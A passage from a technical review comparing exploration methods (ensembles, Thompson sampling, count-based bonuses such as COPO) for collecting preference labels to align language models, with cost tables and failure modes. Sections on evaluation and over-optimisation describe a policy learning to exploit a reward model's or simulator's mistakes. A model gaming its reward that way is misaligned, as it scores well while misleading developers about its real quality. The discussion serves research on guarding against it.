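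SEA's and COPO's margins over the kind of bonus used in XPO and SELM don't show how the two methods would compare in either setup, because that bonus performs differently in each. In the summarisation experiments, XPO's advantage over passive DPO disappeared above 1 billion parameters. In the AlpacaEval experiments, SELM beat online DPO by 2.1 points on a 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.5 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

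### What simulated annotators leave out

Simulated labels let researchers repeat an experiment many times, but they may be easier to learn from than human labels. The simulator that Dwaracherla and colleagues used agreed with about 75% of human choices in held-out helpfulness data. Some of its errors come from disagreement between people, which no model could predict, and others come from real differences between the simulator and human taste.

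In their study and in the one by Asghari and colleagues, the simulator assigns each response a reward and follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The learner also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, so these experiments can't show how well exploration works when real preferences don't fit that assumption. The simulator also comes from the same family of models as the learner, which may make its preferences easier for the learner to represent. Both groups chose a simulator much larger than the learner to make the simulator's preferences harder to imitate.

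The studies also differ in how noisy their labels are. When Dwaracherla and colleagues queried their simulator twice about the same pair, it gave the same label about 62% of the time on average, the rate expected if one response is preferred 75% of the time. SEA's main experiments used a reward model that always gives the same label for a given pair. Without noise, any label that the learner can't predict is informative, so these experiments don't test whether the ensemble can distinguish lack of knowledge from randomness. The GPT-4o-mini experiment tests this to some extent.

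In the main experiments of all three studies that selected pairs with an ensemble, the simulator that labeled the pairs also scored the final model. A policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would therefore score well, and a method that learned the simulator's preferences faster would also find those mistakes faster. COPO's results are less vulnerable to this problem because PairRM supplied the labels and a GPT-4 model judged the answers.

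### Savings in labels and gains in quality

The main results in these studies measure different things. SEA's factor of 2 to 5 and the two tenfold reductions refer to the number of labels needed, while COPO's results are differences in win rate after a fixed amount of data. A large reduction in labels can correspond to a small improvement in the model when performance rises slowly with more data.

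On the curve that Asghari and colleagues fitted, a method with $b = 0.1$ and a win rate of 80% would need ten times as many labels to reach about 84%. Another method that reached 84% with the original number of labels would therefore need only a tenth as many labels as the first. If $b$ were 0.3, the same tenfold reduction would correspond to a rise from 80% to 90%. COPO's 2.4-point lead over online DPO on Llama-3 could therefore represent a large reduction in labels or a small one, and three rounds on a fixed dataset aren't enough to tell which.

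The experiments also differ in how often training incorporates new feedback. At 64 labels per update, 200,000 labels give 3,125 updates, while SEA's 50,000 labels give about 390 batches of 128. In COPO's three rounds, the bonus can influence which responses go to the ranking model only twice. A count-based learner that updated as often as SEA might do much better than COPO did, or its learned counts might become unreliable as the policy changed.

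## Which costs and conditions decide between them in practice?

Using fewer labels saves money only if the method costs less than the labels it replaces. Choosing pairs with an ensemble requires many candidate responses and a reward model, while COPO adds little to the cost of ordinary online DPO.

### What one labelled pair costs

The table compares two systems. One uses a 100-member ensemble to pick two of 16 candidate responses, as Asghari and colleagues do. The other, COPO, generates one new response and uses a small counter. In this simplified comparison, both systems train the policy with DPO, and every large model has nine billion parameters. One unit is the arithmetic needed to run such a model once over one response. Generating a response takes about one unit, scoring it takes another, and training on it takes about three. The totals exclude the arithmetic for processing prompts.

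| Work per labelled pair | 16 candidates, 100-member ensemble | COPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 16 | 1 |
| Scoring or counting them | 16 | 1 |
| Training the reward model | 6 | 0 |
| Training the policy on the bonus | 0 | 3 |
| Training the policy with DPO | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 46 | 13 |

The ensemble's small networks add almost nothing to the total. There are 200 of them, a prior network and a differential network for each member, so scoring 16 candidates takes 3,200 runs. But each run covers a whole response, while the transformer processes every token. If a response has 500 tokens and the 200 networks together have 5% as many parameters as the transformer, all 3,200 runs add less than 0.002 units to the total. COPO's counter has only about 132,000 weights, and its one unit in the table is the language model pass that supplies its input.

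The compute used for selection therefore goes to generating and scoring candidates, so a system that already does both can add an ensemble with almost no extra compute. For example, the plain online version that Asghari and colleagues tested also generates 16 responses per prompt. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because a separate nine-billion-parameter reward model takes 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and training it takes several times more. Bai and colleagues trained COPO on four GPUs with 40 gigabytes each.

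The working systems generate more text than the table suggests. After each batch of labels, Asghari and colleagues generate 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts just to train the policy, which brings the total to 32 responses per label. SEA generates 20 responses per prompt but sends only 70% of its pairs to the annotator, so it generates about 29 responses per label, compared with two for passive training. Even when SEA needs only a half to a fifth as many labels as passive training, it generates about three to seven times as much text. Scoring that text takes relatively little compute because SEA's reward model has only 0.4 billion parameters.

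### When labels cost more than computation

Let $p$ be the price of a label in the same units, and suppose that COPO needs $s$ times as many labels as the ensemble method to reach the same quality. The two methods then cost the same when

$$p = \frac{46 - 13s}{s - 1}.$$

If selection halves the number of labels, the break-even price $p$ is 20 units, or about 1.1 cents at one second of GPU time per unit and 2 dollars per GPU-hour. If COPO needs only 10% more labels, $p$ rises to 317 units, or about 18 cents. An annotator who earns 20 dollars an hour and spends a minute on each pair costs 33 cents per label, so even the smaller saving would pay for the computation. These prices are illustrative, and the experiments described above don't measure $s$ for these two methods.

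The answer changes when a small model supplies the labels. PairRM, which labels COPO's data, has 0.4 billion parameters, so comparing two responses takes about 0.1 units. Selection would then lower the total number of units only if it cut the number of labels by a factor of more than 3.5. Otherwise, collecting more labels would take fewer units than generating more candidates.

COPO's way of forming pairs would also waste human annotators' work. It trains on the best and worst of three responses, but the stored label ranks only two of them, so annotators would have to rank the new response against those two. If the new response is equally likely to come first, second or third, this takes 5/3 comparisons on average. A third of the time it comes second and is left out of the training pair, so each pair that contains a new response takes 2.5 comparisons on average. A developer who pays for labels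 could instead compare the new response with one stored response and train on that result.

### What a developer has to tune

COPO has one main setting, the bonus weight $\alpha$, but its best value can vary between models. Bai and colleagues used 0.1 for Llama-3 and 0.01 for Zephyr, although the two models are about the same size. A short trial may not find the right value, since weights of 0.1 and 0.5 gave Llama-3 almost the same score after one round. Bai and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight automatically during training.

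An ensemble has more settings, including the number of members, the scale of the prior and the number of candidates. Liu and colleagues used a coarse search to choose how strongly to pull the weights toward their initial values. They also found that training the reward model on five batches of stored labels per step was enough for reasonable accuracy. The number of members hardly needs tuning when each one takes so little computation, since a developer can use 100.

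The prior's scale matters more, but Thompson sampling's choices change gradually with it. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the learner picks B in 37% of draws. It would pick B in 26% of draws if every standard deviation were half as large, and in 43% if every one were twice as large. The optimistic rule instead switches from A to B all at once.

A developer can also check an ensemble before training a policy, by testing its joint predictions on stored labels. This check covers mostly familiar kinds of response, so it may miss a prior that is too narrow for unfamiliar ones. The bonus weight $\alpha$ can't be checked this way because it doesn't predict labels, so the developer has to train a policy with it and see how good the policy is.

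### Large batches and late labels

Bandit theory usually assumes the learner updates after every label, but language model systems collect labels in batches. Until the next update, a deterministic rule makes the same choice whenever it faces the same options. In the example, an optimistic rule that favours B would pick it for all 128 copies of a prompt in a batch, while Thompson sampling would pick A about 81 times and B about 47 times.

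Many comparisons in a real batch can test the same feature, even when their prompts differ. Suppose a linear reward model has two untested features, each with a weight whose prior variance is 1. By the Laplace approximation, 64 evenly matched comparisons that all test one feature reduce its variance to 0.06 and leave the other at 1, for a total variance of 1.06. Splitting the comparisons equally reduces the total to 0.22. Thompson sampling would tend to split them if its draws favoured each feature about equally often.

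An ensemble alone doesn't solve this problem, because variance selection is also deterministic. Asghari and colleagues choose each of the 64 pairs in a batch separately, without considering what information the other 63 will provide. A small ensemble also limits how much Thompson draws can vary, since SEA's 20 heads can yield at most 20 different first responses to a prompt. COPO could get some variety by sampling randomly from its policy, but it generates responses at temperature zero.

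When labels are late, counts have one advantage: they depend only on which responses the annotator receives, so a system could update them as soon as it sends a pair. The bonus would then shrink within the batch, which could change the next choice. COPO doesn't do this, because it trains its counter once per round. A system can also update part of a posterior before the label arrives. The Laplace approximation's matrix depends only on the compared pair and its predicted win probability, so the uncertainty can shrink, but the estimated rewards can't change without the label.

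Human annotation may require much larger batches than those in the experiments. If each of SEA's roughly 390 batches took a day to label, training would last more than a year. With batches of 5,000 pairs, it would take ten days, but the reward model would choose each batch without learning from any of the pairs in it. The frequent updates in these experiments are therefore more realistic with live users or model-generated labels than with a team of annotators.

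Late labels also cause a mismatch between the policy and its training data, because an older version of the policy generated the responses. A reward model can still learn from them, since a response's reward doesn't depend on which policy generated it. DPO trains the policy directly on these outdated responses, so delay probably hurts it more. Even without human annotators, SEA's learner and the processes that generate responses sometimes wait for each other. Liu and colleagues suggest letting a slightly outdated policy generate the next batch, but leave this for future work.

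Bai and colleagues remark that collecting $k$ comparisons per iteration would improve their regret bound by a factor of $1/\sqrt{k}$, but this improvement comes from counting regret by iteration. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for 10,000 labels collected one at a time is $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. With batches of 100, there are 100 iterations and the bound falls to $\sqrt{100}/\sqrt{100} = 1$, but each iteration's policy now produces 100 comparisons, so the total counted by comparison is again 100. They give no separate proof for batches. Such a proof would have to account for a single policy generating the whole batch, since even a very large batch won't include an answer that this policy never gives.

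### Novelty without quality, and confident mistakes

A count-based bonus goes wrong when new kinds of text are worse than familiar ones. Zephyr's answers grew longer, which may be an example, but this is less certain because its bonus weight was only 0.01. Llama-3's weight was ten times as large, and its answers did not get longer than the baselines'. Bai and colleagues suggest combining the bonus with existing methods for controlling length.

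Thompson sampling can also select strange text, because ensemble members may disagree about it. If a candidate is novel but poor, the system uses one label, which trains the reward model to score that response lower. A bonus in the policy loss, by contrast, makes the policy more likely to write such text. COPO still applies the bonus in its last round, so the final model may keep some of this tendency. Setting the bonus weight to zero in that round might reduce it.

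When all the members of an ensemble give a good kind of answer similar scores that are too low, Thompson sampling and variance selection may never choose it. A count-based bonus can still favour it, provided that the counting method distinguishes it from answers already seen.

Continued training can also cause such mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that models trained on a changing stream of data can forget what they learned earlier. SEA partly guards against this by training its heads on random samples of all stored labels. The method of Asghari and colleagues uses the latest batch for each update. If the shared backbone forgets something, all the heads may change in the same direction, in which case their disagreement won't reveal the error.

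One precaution is to choose some of the pairs to be labeled at random. If 5% of 10,000 labels go to randomly chosen pairs, they cover 1,000 responses. A kind of answer that the policy produces 1% of the time would appear about ten times, however poorly the ensemble rated it. These labels would also show whether the ensemble's predictions are accurate on ordinary responses.

### Noisy and cyclic preferences

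Careless annotation makes rewards look closer together. If one response should win 95% of comparisons but annotators record the wrong winner 20% of the time, it wins only 77%, and the fitted reward difference falls from 2.9 to 1.2. Thompson sampling then explores more, because a random draw can more easily reverse a smaller difference. COPO's bonus stays the same size while the evidence from the labels gets weaker, so a value of $\alpha$ that worked with careful annotators may now be too large.

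Cyclic preferences can make a Bradley–Terry reward model's predictions wrong even when its posterior is narrow. Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and that annotators have compared A with B and B with C 100 times each. The fitted rewards predict that A beats C 84% of the time, but A wins only 30%. Because the posterior is narrow, Thompson sampling with a redraw would almost always compare A with B instead of A with C. COPO's counts wouldn't show that A and C haven't been compared, because each has appeared 100 times.

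Chen and colleagues studied what such cycles do over many rounds of training. In their model, the current policy supplies a share $m$ of the responses, and the reference policy also follows the current one to an extent $\rho$, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for full replacement. Three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability $1/2 + a$. Under identity preference optimisation, the policy keeps oscillating if

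$$\rho^2 + \frac{a^2 m^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

SEA keeps its reference fixed, so $\rho = 0$. With 70% win rates and every response coming from the current policy, the formula predicts oscillation when $\beta$ is below about 0.115. COPO replaces its reference after every round, so $\rho = 1$, and the formula predicts oscillation for any such cycle if the current policy supplies some of the responses. Chen and colleagues reach similar conclusions for DPO. However, COPO runs for only three rounds, which leaves little time for oscillation, and the analysis includes neither Thompson sampling nor an exploration bonus.

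When people rank the responses consistently, fully replacing the reference also makes the policy gradually concentrate on the top response until it produces almost nothing else. A count-based bonus might slow this down, because it favours responses that have become rare.

Chen and colleagues also simulated these dynamics with scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They built 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 with a consistent ranking, each over four responses. Following the current policy more closely led to stronger oscillation in the cyclic sets and more concentrated policies in the others. The counts of each type don't measure how common cycles are in practice, because the simulation compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality.

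### Over-optimising a learned reward

A policy may score highly on a learned reward because of the reward model's mistakes. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate makes this more likely. If 16 responses are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution, the highest score overstates the response's quality by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. With 100 responses, it does so by about 2.5.

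During exploration, a label can correct a mistake in the reward model. Such mistakes are more dangerous when the learned reward also trains the policy, as it partly does in SEA. Asghari and colleagues' method relies on the reward model even more, because the model's predictions determine every policy update. If the ensemble's members share an error, the policy can learn to exploit it without the system ever requesting the label that would correct it.

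COPO has no learned reward model of this kind, but it still depends on the model that ranks its responses. Bai and colleagues warn that reward models trained on narrow data may score unfamiliar responses too highly. A novelty bonus would make that error worse.

An ensemble provides a possible safeguard, because a developer can subtract its uncertainty from the reward during policy training. In the running example, subtracting one standard deviation from each mean leaves A at 0.9 and B at 0.2, which favours A. A system could therefore ask annotators about B while training the policy cautiously toward A. This would not help if all the ensemble members were wrong in the same way.

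### Using a bonus and an ensemble together

A system could add a bonus to the policy's training loss and use an ensemble to choose which candidates to label. The bonus would make rare kinds of answer more common among the candidates, and the ensemble would keep the system from labeling candidates that no plausible reward function scores highly. If the bonus raised a good answer's probability from 0.1% to 1%, its chance of appearing among 20 candidates would rise from 2% to 18%.

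In the calculation above, the combination needs about 42 units before DPO training, compared with 38 for selection alone. The counter should include only responses that annotators have compared. If it counted all 16 candidates instead of the two in the labelled pair, counts would grow eight times too fast, and the bonus would be about 2.8 times too small.

The experiments provide only indirect evidence for this design. Bai and colleagues tested best-of-5 sampling as an alternative to the bonus, and Liu and colleagues compared SEA with XPO. Neither study combined the two methods, for example by adding XPO's term to SEA. To find out whether the gains add up, researchers could test four versions of the same system, with and without the bonus, each using either random or ensemble-based selection.

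### Which method suits which conditions?

The table matches conditions to methods. "Reasoning" marks entries that rest on the arguments and calculations above, without a direct test.

| Condition | Method it favours | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Live users see both responses | Two Thompson draws | Experiment with a simulated annotator; theory for an exact posterior with the feel-good term |
| Paid annotators label the pairs | One Thompson draw, then variance selection | Experiment with a simulated annotator |
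| Large batches or late labels | Thompson draws from a large ensemble, or counts that update before labels arrive | Reasoning |
| Little computation or memory | Count-based bonus, or the simpler term in SELM and XPO | Reasoning |
| No separate reward model | Optimistic bonus added to DPO | Experiment, with mostly small and inconsistent gains |
| Cheap labels from a small model | More labels, with or without a bonus | Reasoning |
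| Good answers too rare to appear among the candidates | Optimistic bonus, possibly with ensemble selection | Theory for exact optimisation; reasoning for the combination |
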